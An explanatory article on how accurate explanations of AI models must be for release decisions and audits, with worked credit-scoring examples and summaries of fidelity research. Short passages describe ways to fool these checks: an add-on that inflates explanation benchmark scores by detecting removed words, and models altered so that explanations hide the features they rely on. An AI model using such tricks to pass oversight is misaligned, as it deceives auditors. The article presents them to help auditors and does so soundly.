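# How Accurate an Explanation of an AI Model Must Be for Oversight Decisions

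## Explanations, models and the decisions that rest on them

An explanation of an AI model is a simpler account, such as a small decision tree or a list of the inputs that counted most, that a person reads in place of the model. Banks, hospitals, regulators and AI developers use explanations when deciding whether a model may go into use, or whether one already in use breaks a rule. Nearly every explanation is an approximation, because an account that matched a large model in every detail would usually be about as hard to read as the model. Readers accept some inaccuracy to get an explanation short enough to check, but there is no standard answer to how much they can accept before the decision goes wrong.

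Reviewers read explanations partly because the models are so large. A large neural network computes its output using millions or billions of learned numbers (its weights), and hardly any single weight means anything that a reviewer could check. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, describes this as a problem for both financial institutions and their regulators. Reviewers also need explanations because a company that sells a model often lets outsiders only send it inputs and see its predictions. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) notes that doctors and regulators are often in this position with commercial models that predict patient outcomes. They can still query the model many times and build a readable imitation from its predictions.

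### Four forms of explanation

A surrogate is an explanation that takes the same inputs as the model and returns predictions meant to imitate the model's. A global surrogate covers every input the model might receive. *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool for questioning explanations, uses a typical method. It trains a neural network on the data, then trains a decision tree, at most three levels deep, on the network's predicted label for each case instead of the true label. The tree applies at most three yes-or-no tests to a case, so it sorts all cases into at most eight groups. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (Munoz, da Costa and colleagues, 2023) uses a tree of the same depth and grades it by the share of cases on which tree and model give the same prediction.

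*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, lists TREPAN as an early example of this idea. Craven and Shavlik published the method in 1995 to extract trees from neural networks. The survey also cites a 2020 proof by Vidal and Schiffer that the approximation can be exact for any random forest (a model in which many decision trees vote), because a single tree can compute the same function. Even the smallest such tree may be far too large to read, though, and so of little use as an explanation.

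Surrogates can also be formulas. Liu and Yang had GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, query 32 models that predict death or dependency after a stroke and write a formula to reproduce each model's predictions in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 for 50%, about 1.4 for 80% and about −1.4 for 20%. Statisticians like this scale because separate influences on a risk can add up on it. Liu and Yang graded each formula by R-squared, the share of the variation in the model's output that the surrogate reproduces. A perfect match scores 1, and a surrogate that always returns the average scores 0.

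The formulas had a mean R-squared of 0.976 and missed the model's log-odds by 0.126 on average, which is about three percentage points for a patient at 50% risk. But their median length was 128 terms, and Liu and Yang concede that such a formula is "not an account that a clinician reads at a glance". A simpler formula of 42 terms, which they fitted by least squares for comparison, reached 0.959. Access to the weights barely helped the language model, whose formulas averaged 0.951 on the two networks where it could also load them, compared with 0.947 from queries alone.

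A local attribution explains a single prediction by scoring how far each input moved it up or down. US lenders need something like this because the law requires them to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the rejection. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for this purpose. The procedure starts from a reference profile that the model would approve and switches the factors, one at a time, to the applicant's values. It then averages each factor's effect on the log-odds of default over every possible order of switching, and the factors with the largest averages become the stated reasons.

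In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but neither raises them alone. A past delinquency adds 3, and a run of credit inquiries adds 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 evenly between the first two factors, giving each a score of 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use entry alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either reason on the notice. The scores correctly divide the total among the factors but are a poor guide to what to fix, which is one reason researchers have several competing metrics of fidelity.

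LIME also produces local scores, by fitting a simple model g to the complex model f around a single case. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes LIME as choosing the g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g matches f near the case, π defines what counts as near, and Ω measures how complicated g is. LIME may therefore choose a simpler g over one that matches f more closely.

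Circuits and replacement models describe a model's inner workings as well as its predictions. A circuit is a subnetwork that researchers have isolated and believe performs a particular task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for one in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. They tested the model on unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". They traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Some detect that a name occurs twice, some steer attention away from the repeated name, and some copy the remaining name to the output.

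To test this account, Wang and colleagues switched off the heads outside the circuit, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences about unrelated people, and checked whether the rest still favoured "Mary" over "John". The circuit did much better than a naive alternative but failed the hardest of their tests. Testing a circuit can also change the mechanism being studied, because certain heads take up the copying only when the experimenter switches off the heads that normally do it.

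A replacement model is a language model in which researchers have swapped some internal components for simpler, readable approximations. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this with an 18-layer model. They replaced its multi-layer perceptrons, the blocks that sit between the attention layers, with a trained substitute built from "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many match a concept that a person can name. With the largest substitute, the replacement model's most likely next token (a word or part of a word) matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the figure for ordinary text could well differ.

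To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the leftover error back in, which guarantees that the patched version's outputs exactly match the original model's. They warn that the patched version may still reach the answer by different steps, and they check for this by disturbing individual features and comparing how the two respond.

### Fidelity and accuracy

An explanation's fidelity to a model is separate from the model's accuracy about the world. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti et al., 2018) defines accuracy as the extent to which a model correctly predicts cases it has not seen. It defines fidelity as the extent to which an interpretable model imitates a black box, with the black box's outputs treated as the correct answers.

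An explanation can be faithful to a model even when the model is bad. *Evaluating Explainability*, by Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (2025), describes a flawed classifier that separates sick from healthy patients using patient information in the background of the image. A heatmap, which colours the regions that most influenced the classifier's output, would highlight the background. A radiologist would find that absurd, but the heatmap would correctly show what the classifier relied on.

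A surrogate can agree closely with a model and still be more or less accurate than it. Suppose a model makes yes-or-no decisions and gets 90% of them right, and a surrogate agrees with it on 95% of cases. If every disagreement falls on a case the model got right, the surrogate is 85% accurate. If every disagreement falls on one of the model's mistakes, the surrogate is 95% accurate, though it matches the model no more closely than before. Two equally accurate systems can also disagree often. Munoz and colleagues include a measure called performance degradation, which is zero when the surrogate and the model are equally accurate. But two systems that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on as many as 20% of cases if they make their mistakes on different cases.

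Besides writing formulas for the eight unaltered stroke models, GPT-6 Astra listed 601 distinct relationships in them that a medical expert would not expect. Liu and Yang then tested each one in patients who had joined the trial later. Only 11% held up, compared with 6% of random pairs of inputs. Misreading of the models is probably not the main cause, because the strongest interactions that Liu and Yang computed directly from the models held up no more often (10%). They think that much of what a flexible model contains beyond the established risk factors is noise, and that a faithful reader will report that noise. Their test could have missed some small but real effects, though it confirmed all 17 of the established relationships they included as a control.

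### Two decisions and two errors

A release decision determines whether a model goes into use, perhaps with restrictions. An audit checks whether a model, usually one already in use, has a stated property, such as treating two groups alike within a set limit. In both cases, the reviewer can make the mistake of approving a model with a serious fault or blocking a sound one.

An unfaithful explanation can lead a reviewer to trust a flawed model or reject a sound one, and the explanation alone rarely shows which error is likely. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) use a heatmap as an example. If the heatmap highlights a sensible part of the image, the model may be sound, or it may be flawed and the heatmap wrong about it. If the heatmap highlights something odd, the fault may lie with the model or with the heatmap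 method. A reviewer who judges the model by whether the heatmap looks sensible will make both errors in some cases. Dembinsky and colleagues consider misplaced trust in a flawed model the more serious error. That is often true, but it depends on the stakes. A hospital that blocks a sound model denies its patients whatever help the model would have given.

Requiring a closer match also pushes the reviewer towards explanations that are hard to read, like the 128-term formulas, or leads the reviewer to reject a short explanation that was good enough for the purpose. There is no standard threshold to apply. Lago and colleagues decline to set one in their framework for medical devices and leave each application to define and justify its own. Dembinsky and colleagues found that few of the metrics in their review come with clear thresholds. A reviewer who wants a tolerance, meaning the largest infidelity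 at which the decision can still rest on the explanation, has to work it out from the decision.

### A credit model and its surrogate

A lender uses a model to decide 10,000 loan applications. The model is too complex to read, so the lender supplies a small decision tree as a surrogate. The tree and the model agree on 9,500 of the applications (95%), so the disagreement rate, d, is 0.05. An auditor must decide whether approval rates differ too much between two groups of applicants, such as men and women. Statisticians call this difference the demographic parity gap. A lender that approves 60% of one group and 52% of the other has a gap of eight percentage points. In this example, the gap is the audited quantity, the property of the model that the auditor's decision depends on.

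An auditor who had the model's 10,000 decisions and each applicant's group could compute the gap directly, without the tree. The auditor in this example has only the applications, the tree, the 95% figure and, at best, a limited number of queries to the model.

In practice the 95% may itself be an estimate. If the lender had compared tree and model on a random 400 applications and found 380 matches, the rate over all 10,000 could be somewhat lower or higher. A confidence interval puts a range on that uncertainty. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that, over many repeated samples, captures the true value about 95% of the time. For 380 matches out of 400 it runs from about 92% to 97%. (The two 95s have nothing to do with each other.)

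The gap's legal weight depends on the jurisdiction. In April 2026 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau decided to stop using statistical evidence of unintended discrimination under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). States such as California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep strict anti-discrimination rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. A lender can always set its own limit.

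*Audit Me If You Can* (2026) reports a real experiment with the same structure. The experiment audited text classifiers for differences between groups in how well a classifier's scores separate the two classes. The surrogate's scores agreed closely with the classifier's after a few hundred queries, but its estimate of the group difference became accurate only after roughly 500 to 750. An auditor who stopped early could have had a surrogate that matched the classifier well on individual cases but gave the wrong disparity. The auditor with the credit tree faces the same problem. The 95% agreement figure does not identify the 500 applications on which the tree and the model disagree, so it may not be enough to justify relying on the tree's gap.

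## What the main fidelity metrics measure

The 95% in the credit example is an agreement rate, the simplest of many fidelity metrics. Dembinsky and colleagues sort the metrics in their review into 41 groups, 18 of which measure fidelity directly. Metrics for surrogates compare the surrogate's outputs with the model's on the same cases. An attribution has no outputs to compare, so its metrics usually change some inputs and check whether the model's output changes as the attribution scores imply.

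### Comparing outputs

Call the model f, the surrogate g and the number of test cases n. Three simple metrics compare the two:

- Agreement rate = (number of cases where g(x) = f(x)) / n. The disagreement rate d is 1 minus this.
- R-squared = 1 − Σ(f(x) − g(x))² / Σ(f(x) − m)², where m is the model's average output.
- Mean absolute difference = Σ|f(x) − g(x)| / n.

The agreement rate needs only decisions, while R-squared and the mean absolute difference need numerical outputs such as predicted risks. They can point in opposite directions. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 35%, and two surrogates imitate its model on five applicants:

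| | Model | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant 1 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Applicant 2 | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Applicant 3 | 34% | 36% | 24% |
| Applicant 4 | 36% | 34% | 46% |
| Applicant 5 | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Agreement rate | | 60% | 100% |
| R-squared | | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| Mean absolute difference | | 0.8 points | 10 points |

Surrogate A gets the risks almost exactly right but puts two borderline applicants on the wrong side of the cut-off. Surrogate B is off by ten points on every risk but gets every decision right. An auditor checking approval rates should prefer B, but if the lender also used the predicted risk to set interest rates, an auditor checking those rates should prefer A.

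Each metric can also make a surrogate look more faithful than it is. If a model approves 95% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everybody agrees with it 95% of the time and explains nothing. R-squared depends on how much the model's outputs vary. A surrogate that is always off by two points scores 0.99 if the model's risks have a standard deviation of 20 points, but only 0.56 if the standard deviation is three points. A mean absolute difference of 0.8 points could mean an error of 0.8 points on every applicant, or an error of 80 points on one applicant in a hundred and none on the rest.

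A concept-based explanation describes an image model's decision through recognisable parts, such as a wheel or a window, and scores how much each part counts. To compare the explanation with the model's output, researchers must first choose a formula that turns the parts back into a prediction. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, found that earlier researchers had chosen complicated formulas, in one case involving a small neural network, that ignored the importance scores shown to the reader. An explanation with completely wrong importance scores would have received the same fidelity score. Kumar and Ahuja use a simple weighted sum instead, and they check that measured fidelity falls as they make the explanation more random, a check that the earlier metrics failed.

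### What a close match can leave out

A surrogate can closely match a model's predictions and still lose the accuracy that made the model worth using. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tests this with a "linearity score", which is the R-squared between a neural network's predictions and those of the best linear surrogate. (A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results.) On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the linearity score was 0.92, but when measured against the true costs, the network had an R-squared of 0.87 and the surrogate 0.67. The surrogate was also less accurate than a linear model that Eshbaugh trained directly on the costs, which reached 0.78.

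The gap between 0.78 and 0.67 is surprisingly wide. If both linear models were fitted by least squares to the same data, they would be nearly identical unless the network's errors followed a linear pattern. To produce a gap of 0.11, that pattern would have to account for most of the network's remaining error (0.13). Differences in how Eshbaugh trained or tested the models may explain part of the gap. The basic point doesn't depend on the exact figure, because the 8% of variation that the surrogate missed could easily contain the network's whole advantage over a simple model.

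In another experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices from areas in the middle 80% of incomes, then tested it on that group and on the richest and poorest tenths. Fidelity was about 0.65 in both the middle and richest groups, even though the network predicted prices more accurately than its surrogate in the middle group and less accurately in the richest. The surrogate's typical error was about 38% larger than the network's in the middle group and about 9% smaller in the richest.

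This matters for release decisions. A hospital or bank often accepts a complex model because it predicts better than a simple one, but a surrogate with a high R-squared may not show where the improvement comes from. Dembinsky and colleagues recommend comparing any surrogate with a simple model trained directly on the data, which would have revealed the problem in the insurance example.

### The infidelity score

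For attributions, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a metric that treats the scores as a forecast. Take a case x, subtract some change I from its inputs, and see how far the model's output falls. The attribution Φ implies its own figure for the fall, which is each input's score times the change in that input, added up (written I·Φ). The infidelity score is the average squared gap between the two:

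infidelity score = average over I of (I·Φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

A score of 0 is perfect, but an attribution's score depends on which input changes are included in the average. For the loan applicant from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy credit use add 4 to the log-odds of default only in combination. Each factor is coded 1 at the applicant's value and 0 when reset to the reference profile. An attribution that assigns 2 to each factor therefore implies that resetting one of them will lower the log-odds by 2. The actual fall is 4, so the squared error is 4. If the test resets both factors together, the implied and actual falls are both 4, and the error is 0. An attribution that assigns 4 to each factor has an error of 0 for single resets, but 16 for the joint reset because it implies a fall of 8.

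Yeh and colleagues prove that this happens generally. If the changes remove one input at a time, the best explanation lists the effect of each removal. If they remove groups of inputs with a certain weighting, the best explanation is the Shapley values, the averages that the Wells Fargo procedure uses. When Yeh and colleagues removed square patches from small photographs, Shapley values had an infidelity score of 5.78, against 2.27 for an explanation designed around square patches. When they switched to the Shapley weighting, Shapley values scored best.

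The score also has no natural scale. One simple method, which measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel, scored 15.99 on one set of photographs and 0.25 on another. A rule such as "accept anything below 1" would therefore set very different standards for different models.

Yeh and colleagues also tested whether explanations with lower infidelity scores are more helpful to people. They trained two classifiers on pictures of a bird or a frog with a caption alongside, so that one relied on the image and the other on the caption. Sixteen people then looked at explanations from four methods and said which half of the picture the classifier had used. Three existing methods had infidelity scores of 0.55, 0.38 and 0.35, and people were right 47%, 50% and 53% of the time, about as often as by guessing. The fourth method, built to minimise infidelity, scored 0.00, and people were right 88%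 of the time.

Each method received only 32 answers, so the three poor results are one correct answer apart. They are no evidence that lowering the score from 0.55 to 0.35 helps readers. The 88% is impressive, but the changes used to compute the score removed one half of the picture at a time, which matches the question people had to answer. The experiment supports choosing changes that fit the reader's question more than it supports the infidelity score in general.

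### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Many explanations of text models only highlight words. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, defined two metrics for such a highlighted passage, which they call a rationale. Let p be the probability that the model gives to its original answer:

- comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the rationale)
- sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale alone)

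Suppose a model is 90% sure that a film review is negative, and the explanation highlights "dull and far too long". If the model is only 30% sure without those words, comprehensiveness is 0.60. If it is 85% sure when given only those words, sufficiency is 0.05. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good. (Confusingly, a low "sufficiency" means that the words are sufficient.) When an explanation scores every word instead of highlighting some, DeYoung and colleagues compute each metric for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results.

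They also scored words at random. On film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.19, compared with 0.06 for random scoring. On pairs of short sentences, LIME reached 0.44 and random scoring 0.08. On yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, no method exceeded 0.03, perhaps because the model was poor at the task. Comparing with random scoring is essential because a comprehensiveness of 0.10 would be mediocre on the film reviews but by far the best result on the Wikipedia questions. Dembinsky and colleagues advise the same comparison whenever a metric lacks a threshold.

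Both metrics are less reliable when parts of the input duplicate each other. If a review calls the film dull in two places, removing one mention may barely change the prediction. An explanation that highlights only that mention would then score near zero on comprehensiveness, even if the model relied on it.

Kumar and Ahuja give two further reasons to distrust removal tests. First, it is often unclear what removing a feature means. An auditor who "removes" an applicant's income has to replace it with another number, and zero would itself raise the predicted risk. Second, the altered cases may be unrealistic, such as a 19-year-old with a 20-year credit history, and a model's behaviour on impossible applicants may be a poor guide to its behaviour on real ones. Kumar and Ahuja cite earlier work in which researchers exploited this by altering a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs so that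 explanations no longer revealed the undesirable features it used on real ones.

A developer can also inflate the scores directly. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes an add-on that raises scores on *ERASER*'s metrics by detecting when words have been removed from a text and changing the model's output in those cases. On a dataset of medical trial reports, the add-on raised the comprehensiveness of one method from 0.13 to 0.61, and of random explanations from 0.05 to 0.65, without changing the model's performance on the task. An auditor who relies on a supplier's own comprehensiveness figure is therefore trusting the supplier not to have done this.

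### Cases that fit the explanation but got another decision

An explanation can also be a rule, such as "refused because income is below $5,000". One test is to find everyone who fits the rule and count how many the model approved. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) uses a measure of this kind, where lower is better, on three credit datasets. LIME, which can produce explanations as conditions, scored 19.78%, 15.71% and 3.33%. Explanations drawn from the model's own rules scored 0% on all three.

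Zhong and colleagues call the LIME percentages false positive rates but do not spell out the denominator. A false positive rate is usually a share of all the cases in which the model made the opposite decision to the one being explained. Suppose a model approves 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 100 applicants fit an explanation for refusal, 20 of whom the model approves. Then 20% of the people who fit the explanation are approved, but the usual false positive rate is 20 out of 700, or about 3%. The LIME result on the first dataset therefore does not necessarily mean that one in five people who fit an explanation had been approved.

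An explanation can also score zero while including a condition that had no effect on the decision. Zhong and colleagues want lenders to give true reasons without revealing enough for a competitor to copy the model, so their method adds conditions to the explanation. If the model refuses everyone with an income below $5,000, the explanation might be "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under". Everyone who fits that description was refused, so the score is zero, even though age had nothing to do with it. Zhong and colleagues defend this by noting that the lender could split its rule into one for people aged 20 or under and one for everybody else without changing any decisions, but a 19-year-old who reads the explanation will reasonably think that being older would have helped.

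The metrics so far differ in what they test as well as in how they calculate it:

| Metric | Claim under test | Inputs compared | How the results combine | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | The surrogate makes the same decisions as the model | The same cases, through model and surrogate | Share of matches | Which cases differ, and by how much |
| R-squared | The surrogate's outputs rise and fall with the model's | The same cases, through model and surrogate | Squared errors relative to the spread of the model's outputs | Small errors that cross the cut-off |
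| Mean absolute difference | The surrogate's outputs are close to the model's | The same cases, through model and surrogate | Average size of the error | Rare large errors, and small ones that cross the cut-off |
| Infidelity score | The scores forecast how far the output will move | A case and altered versions of it | Average squared error of the forecast | Any kind of change left out of the test |
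| Comprehensiveness | The prediction depends on the named inputs | A case with and without those inputs | Fall in the output, sometimes averaged over several lengths | Inputs that duplicate each other |
| Sufficiency | The named inputs are enough for the prediction | A case and a version with only those inputs | Fall in the output, sometimes averaged over several lengths | Other inputs that the model also used |
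| Share with another decision | Everyone who fits the explanation gets the same decision | All test cases that fit the explanation | Share of exceptions | Irrelevant conditions, and cases that don't fit |

### Why metrics disagree

Shanklin and colleagues use a small example with three explanations of the same prediction to show that the infidelity score, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank a different explanation highest. Their model has four inputs and outputs a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing input 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers that output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. When a metric needs a short list of inputs, it uses the two that the explanation scores highest.

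| Explanation (scores for inputs 1 to 4) | Top two inputs | Infidelity score (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| Q: 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| R: 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Although explanation P exactly predicts the effect of removing any single input, it has the worst sufficiency and comprehensiveness of the three. Input 1 is valuable only in combination with others. Removing it lowers the score by 12 points, but inputs 1 and 2 alone give a score of only 1. Inputs 2 and 3 alone give 7, so Q has the best sufficiency. Removing inputs 3 and 4 reduces the score to 1, so R has the best comprehensiveness.

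Shanklin and colleagues built this example to prove that reversals are possible. It doesn't show how common reversals are, but the paper cites other studies that document disagreements between metrics. It traces the disagreements to three choices. The first is how to interpret the explanation. The infidelity score tests the attribution as a forecast of how much the output will change, while comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction depends on the inputs the attribution ranks highest. The second choice is which altered inputs to compare with the original.

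The third is how to combine the comparisons. One metric in the survey uses the correlation between forecast and actual falls instead of the squared error. Halving all the scores in explanation P would leave the correlation for single removals at 1 but raise the infidelity score from 0 to about 9.9. Correlation is therefore good enough for a reader who only wants to know which inputs matter most, but not for one who plans to use the scores to estimate a new result.

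Imperfect measurement of one underlying quantity wouldn't explain the disagreement, because the figures in the example are exact and still conflict. Shanklin and colleagues don't think it comes from different views of what faithfulness means either, since every metric they examine checks a claim about the model against the model's behaviour. They argue that an attribution doesn't come with a single definite claim, so somebody has to supply one, and only the use of the explanation can show which claim is right. The argument is convincing for the eight metrics they analyse, all of which hold the model fixed and vary its inputs, but they leave out tests that retrain the model.

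A reviewer should write down what they intend to conclude from an explanation before choosing a metric, because a supplier who is free to choose the metric afterwards can usually find one that makes the explanation look good.

### Credit denial notices in the United States

Shanklin and colleagues test their approach on US credit denial notices. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, implemented by Regulation B, requires lenders to state the principal reasons for a denial. According to the official interpretation, these reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not omit any factor that was a principal reason. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Lenders also do not have to use a particular method to choose the reasons or meet a minimum score on any fidelity metric.

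The duty to give accurate reasons still applies despite recent changes in policy. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in circulars issued in 2022 and 2023 that the duty applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms, but it withdrew both circulars in 2025. Its 2026 rule on unintended discrimination kept the notice requirement and the ban on intentional discrimination. Shanklin and colleagues point out that neither the statute's requirement nor the official interpretation of it changed.

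Zhong and colleagues read US law as requiring completely faithful explanations. Even so, a lender would have to decide what the explanation should be faithful about, as the applicant with the short credit history shows. Besides the joint 4 from short history and heavy credit use, the delinquency adds 3 and the inquiries add 2.5. For three possible two-reason notices, the figures come out as follows:

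| Reasons on the notice | Fall in log-odds if the applicant corrects both | Log-odds added if only these two factors are adverse | Largest fall from correcting just one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 3 |
| Short history and heavy credit use | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heavy credit use and delinquency | 7 | 3 | 4 |

The Wells Fargo procedure splits the joint effect, so its notice lists delinquency and inquiries. The same notice scores highest on sufficiency, because those two factors add the most by themselves. Ranking each factor by what correcting it alone would achieve puts short history and heavy credit use on the notice. A notice listing delinquency and either heavy credit use or short history scores highest on comprehensiveness. All of these notices list factors that the model used.

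Shanklin and colleagues look to the purposes of the notice. Congress wanted notices to discourage discrimination, because a lender that must state its reasons will find it harder to act on bad ones. It also wanted applicants to learn where they fell short and to catch mistakes in their records. If the entry for credit use is wrong, a notice that lists only the delinquency and the inquiries gives the applicant no reason to check that entry. Splitting the joint effect avoids counting the same 4 points twice, but this does little for the applicant, because the notice doesn't report points.

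Heavy credit use and delinquency look like the most helpful pair for this applicant. The pair includes one of the two most valuable single corrections, and its second line names a factor whose effect the first correction would not already remove.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would not work as a general rule, though. Suppose the model instead adds 4 whenever at least one of two factors is adverse, and the applicant has both. Correcting either one alone leaves the 4 in place, so both factors score zero and the notice might omit them. The Wells Fargo procedure would still give each a score of 2. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that in some cases the purposes of the notice count against splitting joint effects, but they do not supply a replacement rule.

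The Wells Fargo researchers allow several choices for the approved profile that the procedure uses as its reference, but their illustration uses a strong one, at the favourable 75th percentile on every input. Shanklin and colleagues prefer someone who only just qualifies. Suppose a rejected applicant has a six-year credit history, the typical applicant who narrowly passes also has six years, and the strong profile has 15. The short history may appear on the notice as a principal reason if the reference is the strong profile, but it has no effect if the reference is the typical applicant who narrowly passes. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation also compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, so the lender has some support in the regulation for choosing that reference.

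## How a high average can hide the fault that matters

The credit tree's 95% agreement rate would be the same whether the 500 disagreements were scattered at random or were all in one group. An auditor comparing approval rates can still work out how far off the tree's result could be.

### How far off the tree's gap can be

Within any one group, the tree may approve some applicants whom the model refuses and refuse some whom the model approves. These errors partly cancel, so the gap between the tree's approval rate and the model's is largest when all the errors go the same way. The gap therefore can't exceed the disagreement rate within the group.

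Suppose the smaller group makes up 20% of the applicants, or 2,000 people. If all 500 disagreements fall in this group, the tree disagrees with the model on 25% of its members, and its approval rate for them could be off by 25 percentage points. The tree is then exactly right about the other 8,000, so the gap between the groups is also off by 25 points. No other arrangement is worse, because one disagreement moves the smaller group's rate by 1/2,000 and the larger group's by only 1/8,000. For a smaller group with share p, and a disagreement rate d no larger than p:

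largest error in the parity gap = d / p

The factor 1/p is the error multiplier, k. Here k is 5, so a disagreement rate of 5% allows an error of up to 25 percentage points, and a rate of 1% allows up to 5. If the tree approves 60% of the larger group and 52% of the smaller one, then at a 5% disagreement rate the model's gap could be anything from 33 points in favor of the larger group to 17 points in favor of the smaller one.

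| Agreement rate | Smaller group is 50% of applicants | 20% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 points | 25 points | 100 points |
| 99% | 2 points | 5 points | 20 points |
| 99.9% | 0.2 points | 0.5 points | 2 points |

A surrogate can hide a real gap between groups while disagreeing with the model on few cases. If the model approves 60% of the larger group and 52% of the smaller, a tree that approves 160 more people from the smaller group shows no gap, yet agrees with the model on 98.4% of applications. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues built surrogates that looked less than half as unfair as the models they explained, but agreed with them on more than 81% of cases in one dataset and at least 90% in three others.

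The bound describes the worst case. If the 500 disagreements were spread randomly across both groups and both directions, the tree's gap would usually be within about one point of the model's. But a surrogate's errors are rarely random. A tree with only three questions has to leave something out, and the omission will matter more for some applicants than for others.

The lender can narrow the range by reporting agreement separately for each group. If the tree matches the model on 95% of each, the gap can be off by at most 10 points instead of 25 (5 from each group, in opposite directions). The auditor can use the same arithmetic to work out how much disagreement to allow in each group, starting from the largest error in the gap they can accept.

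### A fault that R-squared barely registers

Suppose the lender's model has a fault that adds 1 to the log-odds of default for 10% of applicants. An affected applicant whose predicted risk should be 30% gets 54% instead. If the lender refuses anyone above 35%, the fault causes it to refuse every affected applicant whose predicted risk should have been between about 17% and 35%.

Now take a surrogate that is exact in every other respect but omits the fault. The fault is worth 1 for 10% of applicants and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 1² = 0.09. Assume that the model's log-odds have a variance of 2 across all applicants. The surrogate's R-squared is then 1 − 0.09/2, or about 0.955. (This lets the surrogate add 0.1 to everyone's log-odds to match the model's average, as a fitted surrogate normally would. Without that adjustment it scores 0.95.)

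This result depends on the assumed variance of 2. With a variance of 1 the surrogate would score 0.91, and with a variance of 4 about 0.98. More generally, omitting a fault of size s that affects a share q of cases lowers R-squared by q(1 − q)s²/V, where V is the variance of the model's output. With a variance of 2, omitting a fault of the same size that affected 1% of applicants would lower R-squared by only 0.005.

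The formulas that GPT-6 Astra wrote for the stroke models had a mean R-squared of 0.976. If those models' log-odds also had a variance of 2, a formula with that score could have missed a log-odds shift of 1 for about 5% of patients. There is no sign that any formula did, but R-squared alone couldn't have ruled it out.

### Gaps in fidelity between real groups

*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the problem shown in these calculations occurs in practice, by measuring fidelity separately for each sex or racial group in four public datasets. This study and concurrent work by Dai and colleagues, which used different metrics, were the first systematic measurements of this kind, and both found differences between groups.

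For each dataset, Balagopalan and colleagues trained a neural network and a logistic regression (a linear model of the log-odds) on half the records. They used another 30% to build explanations and compared these with the models on a final 10%. They tried four explanation methods: LIME, a small decision tree, a generalised additive model (which adds up a separate curve for each input) and SHAP, which scores inputs using Shapley values. None of the models or explanations used sex or race as an input.

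The results for the neural networks, in percentage points, include how far agreement in the worst-served group fell below the overall rate:

| Dataset and prediction | Groups | LIME: worst group's shortfall | Tree: worst group's shortfall | Error in the tree's parity gap | Network's own parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48,842 US adults: income above $50,000 | Sex | 6.9 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 16.1 |
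| 20,427 law students: passing the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 21.4 | 11.5 | 4.9 | 13.7 |
| 21,139 intensive care patients: death | Sex | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 6,150 criminal defendants: reoffending | Race (two groups) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 21.8 |

The law school results are the most worrying, because an auditor who knew only the overall agreement rate would have overestimated LIME's fidelity for one racial group by 21 points. On the defendants' records, fidelity was nearly even across groups. The gaps were mostly smaller for the logistic regressions than for the networks, perhaps because a simple explanation omits less when the model is also simple.

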